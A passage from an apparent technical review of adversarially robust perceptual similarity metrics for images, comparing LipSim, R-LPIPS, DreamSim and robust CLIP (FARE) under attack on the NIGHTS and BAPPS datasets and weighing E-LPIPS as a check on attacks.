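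The guarantee covers only very small changes. Since M equals the size of f(x) · (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) and f(x) has length 1, R cannot exceed 1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 size of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.7 steps out of 255. An attack that moves every value by 8 steps has an L2 size of 12.2, far outside the guarantee.

Bounding a metric's sensitivity keeps it from overrating changes to an image, but not from underrating them. A function that gives every pair of images a distance of 0 satisfies the bound and underrates every visible change. LipSim is useful because Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained its network to imitate DreamSim and then fitted it to human choices.

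### Robust CLIP features

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They retrain its image encoder with FARE, which minimises the largest change in the encoder's output that any perturbation within 4/255 can cause. They then compute the distance between two images from the angle between their output vectors.

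They compared this metric with earlier ones on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a dataset of forced choices between synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects. The attack changed the original image by up to 4/255, which affects its distances to both of the other images at once. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
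|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

LipSim scores 11 points lower on NIGHTS than DreamSim, the metric it imitates. Robust CLIP is more accurate than ordinary CLIP even without an attack, which is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that are meaningless to people.

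The success on NIGHTS only partly carries over to BAPPS, whose distortions are closer to those in adversarial images. Even the best version gets only 30.2% right on BAPPS under attack, so the attack reverses more than half of its correct choices. The BAPPS results for R-LPIPS and LipSim need checking, because the paper gives both metrics identical scores under two different attacks.

Robust CLIP is better suited to filters than to measuring visibility, because a filter should ignore an adversarial perturbation whether or not a person can see it. One test used perturbations of up to 8/255 to make a detector classify sexually explicit images as safe. Robust CLIP still identified 75.0% of the images, compared with 35.2% for R-LPIPS and 4.2% for ordinary CLIP.

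A measure of visibility should register changes that people can see, but FARE trains the network to give nearly the same output for every change within 4/255. A majority of the viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed perturbations of that size, so a metric built on FARE features may underrate the noise that an attack adds. Croce and colleagues didn't test this, but in another experiment they changed a grey image until its features matched those of a photograph. Ordinary CLIP produced meaningless noise, while robust CLIP produced a picture with the right content. Such a picture can match the photograph's features closely, but a viewer could still tell the two apart.

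Of the four repairs, E-LPIPS has the most direct evidence to support using it to check whether an attack exploits LPIPS, because Kettunen and colleagues tested it against large visible changes. It needs a new calibration with viewers before a particular score can be taken to mean that a change is invisible, and it is no longer independent evidence if the attack optimises it too.
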